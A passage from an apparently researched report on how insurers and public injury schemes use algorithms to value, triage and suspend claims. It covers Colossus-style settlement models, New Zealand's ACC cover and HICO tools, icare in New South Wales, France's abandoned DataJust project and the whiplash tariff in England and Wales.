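The first model reproduces the gap exactly. It would also score perfectly if the insurer tested it on similar closed claims, because it predicts every payment to the dollar. If the injury was really worth $20,000, the insurer underpaid those 60 people by $480,000 in total, and no test against past payments would reveal the underpayment.

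Removing the input helps in the second model, where the unrepresented claimant's forecast rises by $3,200. It doesn't help in the third, because most people in the training set had no lawyer and the median follows the majority. In a real model, other inputs could also stand in for the missing one. For example, if people in some neighborhoods rarely hire lawyers, a model that includes ZIP code can learn to forecast less for them.

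The forecasts can then become self-fulfilling, as tuning could, because if most unrepresented people accept $12,000, those settlements enter the next training set. In Colossus this feedback affected only the dollar values, but in a predictive model it can affect how much every input counts. Guidewire, which sells software to insurers, makes a related point about triage in *The Claims Moment of Truth*, that the final cost of an injury claim depends partly on how the insurer handles it early on. A claim might end up expensive because a model sent it to an overloaded junior adjuster.

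An insurer could reply that nobody knows what it owed for pain, and that past settlements are the only large record of what both sides accepted. Some of the $20,000 settlements might also have been too generous. These are fair reasons not to treat the higher figure as the true one, but they don't justify relying on the lower one. An insurer could check its forecasts against jury verdicts or claims in which both sides had lawyers, though the comparison would be rough because those cases tend to involve more serious injuries or harder disputes.

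Old settlements also go out of date. The average US payout on personal auto injury claims rose 21% in two years, according to CCC (2026), which attributes the increase to greater use of lawyers and rising healthcare prices, among other causes. A model trained on two-year-old payments without adjustment would predict $10,000 for a claim that now settles for $12,100, which is 17% too low. Updating the model once a year would reduce the error but not remove it, because an injury claim may take many months to close and can't be used for training until then.

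### Forecasting who will hire a lawyer

Hong left the field for legal representation out of the 2002 data because most claimants decide whether to hire a lawyer after the accident, so the insurer would not know at the start of the claim. Some models are designed to predict that decision. The State Farm patent describes training a model on past claims to estimate how likely an injured person is to have a lawyer, and whether the claim will lead to a lawsuit, a demand letter or arbitration. Claims likely to involve any of these could go to a separate tier.

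Vendors present these predictions as a way to save money. CLARA Analytics' *Lower attorney involvement* gives insurers ten data points that can predict litigation in auto claims, including the accident's location, the number of vehicles and the shorthand notes adjusters type during phone calls. DataRobot lists less attorney involvement among the benefits of better triage and attributes it to improved communication.

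Insurers have legitimate uses for the prediction. Guidewire cites an Insurance Research Council estimate that claimants with lawyers settle for about 3.5 times as much as others with comparable injuries, so an insurer that ignored the difference would set aside too little money. An adjuster who calls an anxious claimant early and explains the process may also prevent a needless dispute. But an insurer could also use the score to identify the people least likely to push back and offer them less. There is no public evidence that any insurer does this, and an outsider would find it very hard to detect because each low offer would look ordinary.

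### Estimating injury from photographs of the car

CCC launched Impact Dynamics in October 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *CCC Introduces Next Generation AI Based Photo Analysis* (2023). The tool estimates the severity of an impact from photographs of the damaged vehicle. Alling, a senior director at CCC, explains that it produces a range for the car's change in velocity, in miles per hour, within minutes. CCC suggests using it to recognize possible injuries, route claims, set reserves (the money an insurer sets aside for a claim) and identify potential fraud. The launch announcement in InsuranceNewsNet's *CCC Introduces Next Generation AI-Based Photo Analysis Capabilities* also mentions "early settlement opportunities".

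The insurer has photographs long before it has medical records, so the tool can help a person who has not yet mentioned an injury. It can also weaken an injury claim. If the photographs show a dented bumper and the tool estimates a change in speed of 5 mph, an adjuster may doubt a claim for eight months of neck pain or refer it to the fraud unit.

Estimating the cost from a picture takes three steps: from damage to change in speed, from change in speed to injury, and from injury to money. Each can introduce errors. The second is the weakest for judging an individual, because two people in the same car experience the same change in speed but may have very different injuries, depending on their age, their posture and the prior condition of their necks. CCC therefore reasonably describes the tool as showing injury "potential". A low potential does not show that a particular person is unhurt.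 Neither Alling's article nor the launch announcement gives an error rate for the speed estimate or compares it with crash recorder data or medical findings.

The State Farm patent describes adding telematics, which is data that a car or phone records about its own movement. A measured change in speed would make the first step unnecessary, but the other two steps would still be needed.

### What insurers and vendors disclose

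The best evidence on how many insurers use such models is a 2021 survey that nine US states conducted through the NAIC. Of the 193 car insurers surveyed, all with more than $75 million in annual premiums, 135 used AI or machine learning for claims and 20 more were building models (Hilton 2023, *NAIC survey*).

| Current use in claims | Insurers, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| Information for adjusters | 96 |
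| Assigning claims to staff | 58 |
| Evaluating images of losses | 55 |
| Determining settlement amounts | 50 |
| Approving claims | 9 |
| Denying claims | 0 |

The zero offers injured people limited reassurance, because an insurer can usually save money on an injury claim without denying it, by making a low offer. About a quarter of these insurers used models to help determine settlement amounts. Cole and colleagues found that these settlement models came mainly from outside vendors, while insurers mostly built their own models for assigning claims. They also found that claims models more often supported human decisions than replaced them. These findings rely on the insurers' own descriptions, and the survey did not measure how often adjusters depart from a model's recommendation.

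The survey also did not count generalized linear models as AI, unlike a later survey of health insurers, according to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). An insurer whose only model was a formula like the one for the Utah driver could have truthfully answered that it used no AI. Colossus probably fell outside the definition too, because people had written its rules in advance. The figures also cover vehicle damage, so the number of insurers that forecast injury costs could be higher or lower than the table suggests. The answers were also five years old by 2026.

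Vendors disclose what their products do, but little about how well they work. Verisk, the group that includes ISO, sells a program called Liability Navigator. *Decision Intelligence for Smarter Claims Outcomes*, a Verisk brochure from May 2026, describes medical and settlement models "built from your own historical data". The program holds more than 18,000 profiles of injury and treatment codes, compares settlements by economic region and shows an insurer its own payment trends. Verisk updates the models every 6 to 12 months. None of the features described would correct for low settlements in an insurer's past claims.

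The brochure gives no figures for accuracy or for differences between groups of claimants. It advertises an eightfold improvement in "applied liability frequency", which seems to mean how often adjusters assign part of the fault to someone other than the insurer's policyholder. That figure does not show whether the adjusters assigned fault correctly.

Nobody has published an independent audit of the accuracy or bias of a commercial model that forecasts injury costs from claim records or photographs. Cole and colleagues recommend that regulators give insurers more specific guidance, including how often to test models, which minimum accuracy and fairness tests to run, and how to record error rates. Those records would help examiners, but an error rate measured against past payments would not reveal the gap between $12,000 and $20,000. Examiners would also need to use individual files to compare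 what similar people received with and without lawyers, the step regulators skipped in the Allstate examination.

Claimants have had little opportunity to check the data themselves. In the 2021 survey, almost all the car insurers who answered said they told consumers no more about the data they used than the law required, except in setting premiums, according to JD Supra's *A Flurry of Algorithmic Activity at the NAIC 2022 Fall National Meeting*. For claims, about 40% of those who answered said they gave consumers more chance to challenge or correct their data than the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on consumer reports, provides, but many insurers did not answer.

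A claimant can correct the facts behind a forecast without seeing it, for example by telling the adjuster in writing about an ambulance ride, a scan result or a symptom that appeared after the first report. This can change the forecast only if the insurer runs the model again. Claimants may never find out that their claim was put on the wrong track, because assigning it to a junior adjuster is not a denial that the insurer has to explain.

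## Automated triage in two public injury schemes, 2016 to 2026

Private insurers seldom have to publish the models that assign their claims to staff. Public injury schemes disclose more, partly because freedom-of-information laws apply to them. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, has released unusually detailed documents. It receives about two million claims a year and pays for treatment, rehabilitation and, when someone can't work, weekly compensation. New Zealanders generally cannot sue for injuries ACC covers, so they depend on the scheme more than the Utah driver depends on any one insurer.

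### The 2017 dispute over a prediction tool

ACC had used risk modeling since at least 2004, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Privacy fears over ACC secret computer*, but this became a public controversy only in September 2017. Three years earlier, a consultant had built the version then in use. According to ACC's *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster*, the model drew on 364,000 past claims and predicted which clients ACC should call before they asked for help, which type of case owner should assist them, and how long the claim would last.

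ACC said the average time to set up weekly compensation had fallen from 11 days to 7 since it introduced the tool, though other changes could have contributed. The New Zealand Herald pointed out that the form clients signed mentioned a claims database but not predictive modeling.

Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents ACC claimants, feared that the corporation would use risk scores to decide when to stop helping people. He told RNZ (2017), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that people with the same injuries might get very different treatment. ACC said its case owners had no individual targets for how long claims lasted but did work toward local and regional ones.

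Three University of Otago researchers listed six questions that any agency using such a tool should be able to answer, according to Scoop's *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned by Otago experts*. Their questions included how accurate the tool was, whether it discriminated, and whether ACC could explain it well enough for a client to appeal a particular decision. They also warned that staff can slip into "autopilot" when a system is usually right.

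### A model that can only accept

A year later ACC was more open about its next project, which automated decisions on cover. Cover is ACC's formal acceptance that a claim meets the legal test, usually because an accident caused the injury. ACC's *Claims approval process* announced the change a month before the launch in September 2018, with a technical summary, a privacy assessment and a report by the accounting firm Deloitte. Forster still said the process was not fully transparent, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*.

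Before ACC introduced automated triage, staff reviewed every claim by hand and accepted about 96% of them. The technical summary, ACC (2018), describes a model trained on 12 million anonymized claims from 2010 to 2016. The model estimates the probability that staff would accept each new claim. The system cannot decline claims. It accepts those that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

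The diagnosis matters more than all the other inputs combined, and the model has a value for each of more than 80,000 diagnosis codes. The other inputs are the claimant's age, the delay in reporting, the location of the accident, certain words in its description, any recent refusal, and how often ACC has accepted claims from the same doctor or clinic. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. The system looks up a number for each input, adds the numbers together and converts the total into a probability:

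probability of acceptance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A sprained ankle reported the next day might have a total of 5.0 (the totals here are invented), which gives a probability of 99.3%. If the same person had waited several months to report it, and the delay took 1.5 off the total, the probability would be 97.1%. With a threshold of 97.73%, ACC would accept the prompt claim at once and send the late one to a member of staff, even though the injury is the same.

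ACC chose logistic regression over neural networks because people could see how each input affected the score. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) acknowledges that this choice sacrificed some accuracy.

Separate rules can override the model's score. If a claim includes several diagnoses and one falls below the threshold, the whole claim goes to staff, so an ankle sprain listed with alcohol poisoning gets a manual review. Very rare diagnoses receive a value of −1,234.5, which no other input can offset. A claim that scores just below the threshold can still be accepted. It passes to a second model, which estimates how complex and costly it will be, and ACC accepts the low-cost ones because investigating them isn't worth the effort.

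### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold means less work for staff and more mistaken acceptances. ACC tested the trade-off on claims from the second half of 2016.

| Diagnoses accepted automatically | Lowest score accepted | Number accepted | Later declined | Share later declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.91% | 12,840 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 99.71% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.09% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.21% |
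| 90% | 97.73% | 115,558 | 409 | 0.35% |

The average does not show how quickly errors rise near the bottom of the table. Moving from 80% to 90% adds 12,840 diagnoses, and ACC later declined 191 of those, or 1.5%. ACC made most of the later refusals because of information that arrived after registration, such as a changed diagnosis, so the model's real error rate was lower.

An expert at ACC reviewed 329 claims that the model would have accepted but ACC had declined. The expert excluded 200, mainly because other rules would have caught them or because the facts had changed later. ACC had correctly declined 119 of the remaining 129 and should have accepted the other 10. The sample was small, and ACC designed the review to find faults in the model, but the review also showed that a high score on a refused claim can point to a mistake by staff.

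ACC began with a cautious threshold, at which the model accepted about 70% of ordinary claims. Specialist claims, such as those for hearing loss or injuries caused by medical treatment, never went through the model. ACC's internal reviews, released in response to an information request (ACC, 2022), show that it lowered the threshold after four weeks because manual claims were putting staff under considerable pressure. It lowered the threshold again in early 2019 to reach a target of 90%. The target rose to 95% during the Covid-19 lockdown in 2020, fell to 93% afterward, and returned to 95% by December. ACC's *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* gives a rate of 92%.

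These changes did not alter the model, but they affected which claims staff saw. As a rough illustration, if staff would decline 4 claims in every 100 and the system accepts 90, staff decline 4 of the 10 they see. If the system accepts 95, staff decline 4 of the 5 they see, unless the system has accepted some of those 4. An assessor who sees mostly doubtful claims may start to expect to decline them. The 2020 review advised against lowering the probability threshold further, but the reason it gave was the cost of wrongly accepted claims.

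### What ACC's checks found

In its first year the system accepted 1.18 million claims. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour, compared with less than 20% before. The average wait only fell from 14 hours to about 12.5 hours, because many claims still needed a person to fill in or correct information before the model could score them.

Each week staff check about 650 claims that the system has accepted. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found 7 that ACC should have declined, or 0.02%. In most of these cases the accident described was not enough to cause the injury. During testing ACC had added words such as "yawn" to the model to catch claims of this kind. ACC's advisers had recommended rebuilding the model if errors exceeded 30 in 20,000, and the worst period had 5.

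Seven is a minimum, since it includes only claims that the checkers found suspicious and the cover team then declined. The reviews also count only mistaken acceptances, which cost ACC money, and not claims that the system held and staff then wrongly refused. The expert found 10 wrongly refused claims, which suggests that such refusals were worth counting.

ACC also checked for bias. In 2019 the system accepted about 90% of claims from every ethnic group, with a slightly higher rate, 92%, for Asian claimants. ACC found no difference between men and women. Before the launch, staff had accepted 97.0% of claims from Māori and 97.6% from Europeans. These comparisons include only people who lodged a claim, so they cannot show whether some groups are less likely to lodge one.

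### How claimants can see their score

A claimant can ask ACC for a copy of their claim file. For claims made after September 2018, the file includes an "initial cover status log", which lists the business rules ACC applied, the probability of acceptance and the complexity score, according to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*. This is a large improvement on Allstate's letters about Colossus, which gave no values.

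A clinic's record of many past refusals lowers its patients' scores, but the privacy assessment advises ACC to consider withholding that record because releasing it could harm the clinic's business. A claimant might therefore see a low score but be unable to find out that the clinic's record contributed to it.

A low score leads only to a manual review, and the staff who decide the claim don't see the score, so it can't sway them directly. ACC's *How we assess claims* gives the example of a woman who falls off a cliff and develops a hernia. Accidents seldom cause hernias, so the system holds the claim, and an employee decides whether ACC will pay for the treatment. If the employee refuses, she can challenge their reasoning.

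Accept-only automation is a strong safeguard because a person makes every decision to refuse a claim. If the software makes a mistake, either ACC loses money or the claimant waits about a day. However, the safeguard does not protect claimants after acceptance, when ACC can still revoke cover or stop weekly payments, or in decisions about how much help they get.

### Four levels of service

After acceptance, other models decide which team will look after the claimant. ACC built them for a new approach called Next Generation Case Management, which it introduced around 2019 and 2020. Its 2022 release describes four levels:

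- Enabled Recovery, in which people manage their own recovery
- Assisted Recovery, in which staff handle tasks as they come up but no one person is responsible for the claim
- Supported Recovery, in which people with complex needs have their own case owner
- Partnered Recovery, in which people with specialist needs have their own case owner

A claim with more than a 4% probability of being a serious injury, such as a spinal cord injury, goes to Partnered Recovery. For other claimants with jobs, a model estimates the probability that they will need weekly compensation within 28 days. For those without jobs, it estimates the probability that they will need help such as home care within six months. If the probability is below a threshold, ACC does not manage the claim unless the claimant or their doctor gets in touch.

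Between October 2020 and April 2021, ACC raised the threshold for workers from 30% to 50% and the threshold for everyone else from 30% to 90%. A retired person with a 60% chance of needing home care would have had active support under the old threshold, but under the new one only if they knew to ask.

When ACC manages a claim, the level of management depends partly on a forecast of how long the claimant will receive weekly compensation. ACC trained the forecasting model on past claims. A forecast of 120 days or more leads to Supported Recovery, and one of 35 to 119 days leads to Assisted Recovery. Certain diagnoses can also put a claimant in either group.

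ACC then reduces every forecast by 5%. Its documentation explains that the business wanted to encourage better return-to-work results and that the cut carries through to the choice of team. This changes the service some people get:

| Model's forecast | After the 5% cut | Team, if nothing else applies |
|---|---|---|
| 130 days | 123.5 days | Supported: a dedicated case owner |
| 125 days | 118.75 days | Assisted: no dedicated case owner |
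| 36 days | 34.2 days | Enabled: manages their own recovery |

A claimant's forecast must now reach about 126 days before ACC assigns a dedicated case owner. A shorter forecast might be a reasonable goal for staff, but using it to decide how much help someone needs is harder to defend, because claimants do not recover faster when ACC changes the number.

ACC has since conceded that the broader approach failed. Its deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, said that ACC had relied less on one-to-one case managers in 2019 and 2020 and that "history proved that that did not work" (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*). ACC had started adding hundreds of case managers about three years before that interview. The government had also commissioned an independent review, Finity's *External review of Accident Compensation Corporation*, to check whether ACC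 had the right plan to reverse its declining rehabilitation performance.

None of this shows that the forecasts were inaccurate, because an accurate model could still have sent people to teams with too few staff to help them. ACC changed its staffing model and its triage together, and it also changed who received attention. According to ACC's *Next generation case management post implementation review*, only 41% of the claims it actively managed involved weekly compensation, whereas the previous approach had given those clients priority.

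### icare's triage in New South Wales

A similar problem arose in Australia. In 2018, icare, the state body that runs workers' compensation insurance for most employers in New South Wales, introduced a claims process that sorted injured workers using the first report of the injury. Those with simple injuries were to manage largely by themselves with little contact, while those with severe or complicated injuries got specialist staff.

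icare changed two other things at about the same time. It gave most new claims to a single agent, EML, instead of dividing them among several competing companies, and it was moving to a new IT platform. Reviews by Janet Dore, whom the state regulator had appointed, and by the accounting firm EY examined the scheme in 2019. Dore found that return-to-work rates had worsened under the new model. She also criticized the lack of competition, which concentrated the risk in one agent.

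A fall in the return-to-work rate matters to claimants because people who are off work longer tend to find it harder to go back. But comparing results before and after 2018 can't show how much of the fall came from triage. Triage may have contributed if workers with simple injuries needed calls that the new process didn't give them. EML may also have had too few experienced staff for the sudden increase in work, which would have slowed recovery in every group. Problems with the new platform could have delayed payments and treatment approvals however well icare had sorted the claims.

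A better test would compare workers just above and just below the cutoff between two service groups. They would have had the same agent, the same computer system and nearly the same injuries, so any difference in their recovery would probably be due to the service they received. ACC could run the same test on people with forecasts just above and below 120 days. Both schemes hold the necessary data.

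icare later returned to using several claims managers. That change addressed the dependence on one company, but it did not by itself give workers a way to question the service group they were in.

### Why triage is hard to appeal

When ACC declines a claim or stops a payment, the claimant can ask an independent reviewer to overturn the decision. A worker placed in Enabled Recovery, or in icare's low-contact group, is still entitled on paper to the same treatment and weekly payments, but loses the person who would have noticed that the physiotherapy wasn't working, suggested a scan or negotiated lighter duties with the employer. If the worker recovers more slowly as a result, no letter records when that became likely.

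ACC can truthfully say that its cover system never declines anyone. That safeguard works for cover but is of little use for triage, because a triage system never declines anyone either and can still leave people worse off.

Schemes have a fair reason not to treat every assignment as a formal decision, because giving two million people a year a right to appeal which team handles their claim would use up staff who could be helping them. A remedy that needs less staff time would be to tell claimants which level they are in and let them request a different one, with a written reply. ACC's design already depends on people coming forward, since a claim below the threshold stays unmanaged until someone makes contact.

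Claimants can also challenge a lack of service by applying for a specific entitlement. For example, a person in Enabled Recovery who is struggling at home can apply for home help. A refusal by ACC is a decision that comes with reasons and a right of review.

### Using AI to find payments that could stop

In October 2025 ACC began trialling software whose purpose was nearly the opposite of the cover model's. RNZ (2025) reported the following month that ACC was using AI to identify long-term claimants who might "benefit from a further review". But according to internal documents quoted by Bradley (2026) in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, the model should "correctly identify claims that can be suspended quickly".

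The tool, Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes (HICO), uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from Anthropic, to read medical notes, correspondence with health providers, scan results and transcripts of conversations between clients and case managers. The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days and had recently had a scan such as an MRI. It excluded severe injuries and other sensitive or complex claims.

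HICO categorized each claim as "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". Within 72 hours, a case manager reviewed each claim marked "suspend" and could send it to a clinical advisor. ACC tried three versions. Staff found that roughly 80% of the first version's results were false positives, and ACC settled on a version that flagged about half of the claims it screened.

Clinical advisors recommended suspension for about 15% of claims when staff had reviewed them manually, and for 23.5% with HICO. The higher rate could mean that HICO was better at finding people whose original injury no longer kept them off work. It could also mean that HICO's label influenced the staff and advisors who then handled the claim. ACC's instructions had staff address "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that it is not related, although the standard question for the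 advisor was more neutral. A fair test would include claims that HICO had not flagged, without telling the advisors which claims it had.

ACC has used the tool fully since June 2026, and it now screens people after 50 days on weekly compensation. Michael Dreyer, another deputy chief executive, told Bradley that HICO does not recommend suspension and that any such recommendation comes from a case manager. This seems to conflict with a category called "suspend", but the documents describe the trial and may not apply to the current version.

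Frampton told Walton that HICO had flagged 2,100 claims and that staff had changed nothing in half of them. In the other half they had increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but he couldn't say how many fell into each group. Without that split, we can't tell whether the tool mostly finds people who need more help or people whose payments ACC can end.

Critics have linked HICO to a sharp rise in suspension letters, from 26,305 in 2024 to 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The tool can explain very little of this rise. Most of it came before the trial began, and even if every changed claim had ended in suspension, that would be about 1,050 people, or 1.5% of the 2026 letters. Frampton said that ACC had started sending the letter when a medical certificate expired, which would raise the count without any change in policy. Other pressure on claimants is well documented.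 The minister responsible for ACC had told it to reduce the number of people on weekly compensation for more than a year, according to Libatique's *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use*. ACC recorded 10,682 exits from its long-term pool in the year to June 2025 and could not accurately determine the main reason for 5,333 of them.

HICO is also less transparent than the cover model. ACC published the inputs to the cover model and gives claimants their scores, but it blacked out the HICO prompts because it said releasing them could give someone an improper advantage. ACC's risk assessment after the trial listed invented content, staff relying too heavily on the tool and unfair outcomes for Māori as risks. An analysis of the trial found no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity, but some age groups were too small for ACC to be certain.

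Unlike a triage level, a suspension is a formal decision, and claimants do get suspensions overturned. Jacob Hamlin, a software engineer with a concussion, lost his weekly payments after a neurologist blamed his symptoms on conditions he already had. He obtained a neuropsychological assessment that attributed them to the concussion, and an independent reviewer reversed the decision. Libatique does not indicate that AI had flagged his claim. Hamlin said he probably would have lost without the private health insurance that paid for his specialist reports. An advocate for claimants estimated that a review takes at least six to eight months.

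The review considers whether ACC was right to stop the payments, not why it looked at that person's claim. Forster thinks thousands of claimants may not know that AI played a part in suspending their payments. During the trial, HICO sent case managers a task called an "Auto Alert". A claim file includes summaries of completed tasks, so claimants who request their files may be able to find out whether AI was involved.

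## Official tariffs and reference algorithms in France and England, 2020 to 2026

Insurers kept the dollar values in Colossus confidential, and later models were trained on settlements that claimants could not see. The French and British governments tried instead to make compensation amounts public. The French justice ministry planned to derive its figures from court judgments with machine learning, but abandoned the plan within two years. The British government set whiplash compensation for England and Wales in a statutory table, which software now helps insurers apply.

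### What France wanted to build

French law has no official scale for injuries. A court must put the victim back, as nearly as money allows, in the position they would have been in without the accident. It values each type of loss separately, usually following a list called the Dintilhac nomenclature. For pain or disfigurement, neither statute nor the highest courts prescribe a method, so the trial judge decides the amount.

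In practice, judges and lawyers consult unofficial guidelines. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier explain in *Legal Metrics Extracted from Court Decisions* that the several guidelines in use lead to quite different results, and that nobody knows how their authors measured the practice they supposedly reflect. Judges may use the guidelines but are not allowed to cite them in a judgment, so a French claimant could receive a sum taken from a table that the judgment never mentions.

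On March 27, 2020, ten days into the first Covid lockdown, the government authorized the ministry to build an algorithm called DataJust. The text, which appeared as the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020), gave the project two years and four purposes:

- evaluating public policy on civil and administrative liability
- drawing up an indicative reference table for injury compensation
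- informing the parties and helping them estimate what a victim could get, to encourage settlement
- informing judges who decide such claims

The algorithm was to learn from civil and administrative appeal judgments from 2017 to 2019. For each type of loss, it would record what the victim asked for, what the other side offered and what the court awarded. It would also record the victim's injuries, medical history, job, income and family ties.

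In *Décret « DataJust » du 27 mars 2020*, the deputy Claire O'Petit asked the justice minister to explain the plan. The minister replied in May 2020 that the table would be purely indicative and would cover only non-economic losses, such as suffering and disfigurement. The two years were a feasibility test, and the public would get access only after a second decree and another consultation.

Learning from judgments had an advantage over learning from an insurer's closed files. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier cite studies of French traffic accidents in which courts awarded victims more than settlements provided, and an estimate that 90% to 95% of injury cases settle. With a free official table, a victim could have compared an insurer's offer with what courts award, which the Utah driver could not do.

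Court awards are also distorted. A French court may not award more than the victim asked for or less than the other side offered, so a low demand can leave a low figure in the record. Studies have also found that women receive less than men, and a table built on average awards would have reproduced that difference unless someone removed it.

### Turning judgments into data

The best first-hand account of the work is *DataJust* (2022), a set of slides from June of that year by the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, the part of the ministry responsible for civil law. Its team collected the judgments and removed those under separate compensation rules, such as asbestos cases. Scripts then marked the parts of each judgment and searched for dates, injuries, types of loss and sums of money. Six legal annotators corrected the results by hand, and the corrected judgments became training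 data for a model that would automate more of the extraction. The team planned a search engine and a reference table on the ministry's public website.

Amounts in judgments proved easier to find than to interpret, because courts reduce an award when the victim was partly at fault. They also reduce it for "loss of chance", when the defendant's mistake only lowered the victim's odds of a better outcome, as a late diagnosis might. For example, a court could value a victim's suffering at €20,000 but award less for either reason.

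| Judgment | Reduction | Sum the court orders |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant fully liable | none | €20,000 |
| Victim 25% at fault | 25% | €15,000 |
| Late diagnosis, 40% loss of chance | 60% | €8,000 |

A program that reads only the final sums would calculate an average of €14,333, 28% too low. The team decided to enter the unreduced amount by hand. Other gaps were harder to fill. Some judgments left out the victim's date of birth, the date the injury stabilized, or the medical rating for a particular loss. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier point out that an appeal court may also uphold the first judge's award without repeating the figures.

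There were also too few judgments. The ministry never published the number, but the two scholars estimate 3,000 to 4,000 from the civil courts and 300 to 400 from the administrative ones. Even at the upper end, 4,400 judgments sorted by sex, five age groups and 20 kinds of injury would average 22 in each of 200 groups. Adding four levels of severity would leave five or six per group, without accounting for the victim's job or family. The archive might contain nobody like the scholars' own example, a divorced nurse of 35 with three children and a head injury from a cycling accident.

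### The legal challenge and the end of DataJust

Lawyers' associations objected almost at once. According to Weightmans' *Artificial intelligence in French personal injury claims*, critics thought an algorithm would violate the principles of full compensation and individual assessment, and feared that an "indicative" average would become a norm. The ministry could fairly answer that unofficial tables already influenced awards and that an official one would at least be open to inspection. ActuIA quoted Sophie Ferry, spokeswoman for the national bar council, who did not oppose the project in principle but objected that it did not guarantee people's rights and that the bar had not been involved.

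La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Its lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argued in *Mémoire complémentaire* that the state was collecting sensitive data to develop an algorithm whose purposes it had not properly defined. He questioned why the project needed data on doctors' fees or a victim's career prospects. Anyone with the case number could find the original judgment, which named the parties. The decree did not require the victims' consent and removed their right to object.

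The ministry answered that development would show which data were useful. *Mémoire en réplique* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2021) argued that this amounted to admitting that nobody yet knew whether the data were necessary. Both sides had a point, since a developer often can't tell which inputs help a model before trying them, but data-protection law expects an organization to justify its use of personal data in advance.

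On December 30, 2021, the Conseil d'État dismissed the challenge. According to Weightmans' summary, the main reasons were that the project was only an experiment and that the data collection was not disproportionate, especially because the ministry anonymized the data first. The anonymization was only partial, since the decree required the courts to hide the parties' names but the ministry still received dates of birth, places of residence and case numbers.

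Two weeks later the ministry dropped the project it had just successfully defended. ActuIA, citing the trade publication *Acteurs Publics*, dated the decision to January 13, 2022. The reported reason was that studying and preventing bias would take too many resources for the tool to reach an indisputable level of performance. The ministry did not confirm this at the time. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier say that it never announced the end of the project, which they date to March 2022, when the two-year authorization ran out.

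The deputy Patrick Hetzel (2022) asked the minister that January how much the project had cost and whether the ministry meant to keep data that the decree required it to delete. His question lapsed unanswered on June 21, at the end of the parliamentary term. That day, ministry officials presented slides at a lunch for injury lawyers and gave their reasons. They said that extensive human supervision was still indispensable, that each judgment contained a very large number of details to extract, and that there were few judgments. With the techniques available, they could not guarantee entirely reliable results.

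Language models have since become much better at extracting details from legal documents, so the first of these obstacles is probably smaller now. Better extraction would not increase the number of judgments, however, or recover a date of birth that the judge left out.

The state has not tried again to build its own tool, and Dartigue, Durand-Jamis and Sontag-Koenig (2025), in *Digitalising Justice*, report that the ministry would rather write a charter for private ones. Companies can build similar estimators from civil appeal judgments, which are now available online. According to Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier, nobody certifies those products or checks their quality. French traffic accident victims have a public database of settlements and awards, which insurers must supply by law, but it omits the victim's exact age and any precise description of the injury.

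### The whiplash tariff in England and Wales

England and Wales set compensation for whiplash by law instead of inferring it from past cases. The Civil Liability Act 2018 defined whiplash as a soft-tissue injury of the neck, back or shoulder suffered in a motor vehicle, other than a motorcycle, through another driver's negligence. For accidents from May 31, 2021, a court must award a fixed sum for the pain of such an injury if the injury lasts up to two years. The sum depends only on how long recovery takes, apart from a small addition for minor psychological injury. The government's aims included lowering insurers' costs and premiums, and it set the sums well below what judges had been awarding.

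The Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025 raised the tariff by about 15%. According to Kennedys' *Personal injury brief market insights July 2025* (2025), the new sums apply only to accidents on or after May 31, 2025. The right-hand column below shows the 2021 sums plus 15%, so the official figures may differ by a few pounds.

| Length of recovery | Accidents from May 31, 2021 | Accidents from May 31, 2025 (approximate) |
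|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £240 | £275 |
| Over 3, up to 6 months | £495 | £570 |
| Over 6, up to 9 months | £840 | £965 |
| Over 9, up to 12 months | £1,320 | £1,520 |
| Over 12, up to 15 months | £2,040 | £2,345 |
| Over 15, up to 18 months | £3,005 | £3,455 |
| Over 18, up to 24 months | £4,215 | £4,845 |

If the Utah driver, with eight months of neck pain, had crashed in England in 2026, compensation for the pain would be about £965. An adjuster could not lower that amount by entering a different code or tuning the program. Lost wages and treatment costs would be added, and the driver's share of fault would still reduce the total.

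The reforms also created an online portal, Official Injury Claim, for people without lawyers, although most claimants still use a representative. It handles adults' claims for road accident injuries worth no more than £5,000. The claimant describes the accident and the injuries, and the other driver's insurer accepts or disputes liability. The claimant then gets a report from an accredited medical expert, and the insurer makes an offer. Either side can take a dispute to the small claims procedure, where the winner generally cannot recover the cost of a lawyer.

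Before 2021, insurers often offered money for whiplash before any doctor had examined the claimant. The 2018 Act bans insurers, lawyers and claims companies from offering, requesting or paying a settlement for whiplash until they have seen medical evidence. Someone whose arm goes numb in the third week is therefore less likely to have already settled. The ban also discourages payments for injuries that no doctor would confirm.

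### What a fixed price takes away

Under the tariff, a claimant can check the insurer's figure in a minute, without a lawyer or access to the insurer's software. Allstate's letters about Colossus did not let claimants do this. But if a claimant thinks £965 is too little for eight months of pain, a judge can add at most 20%, and only if the whiplash is exceptionally severe or the circumstances are exceptional. A violinist who cannot play for those eight months gets the same starting sum as someone whose injury barely affects their work. Even with the full 20%, the violinist would get about £1,160, less than the standard award for a ten-month injury.

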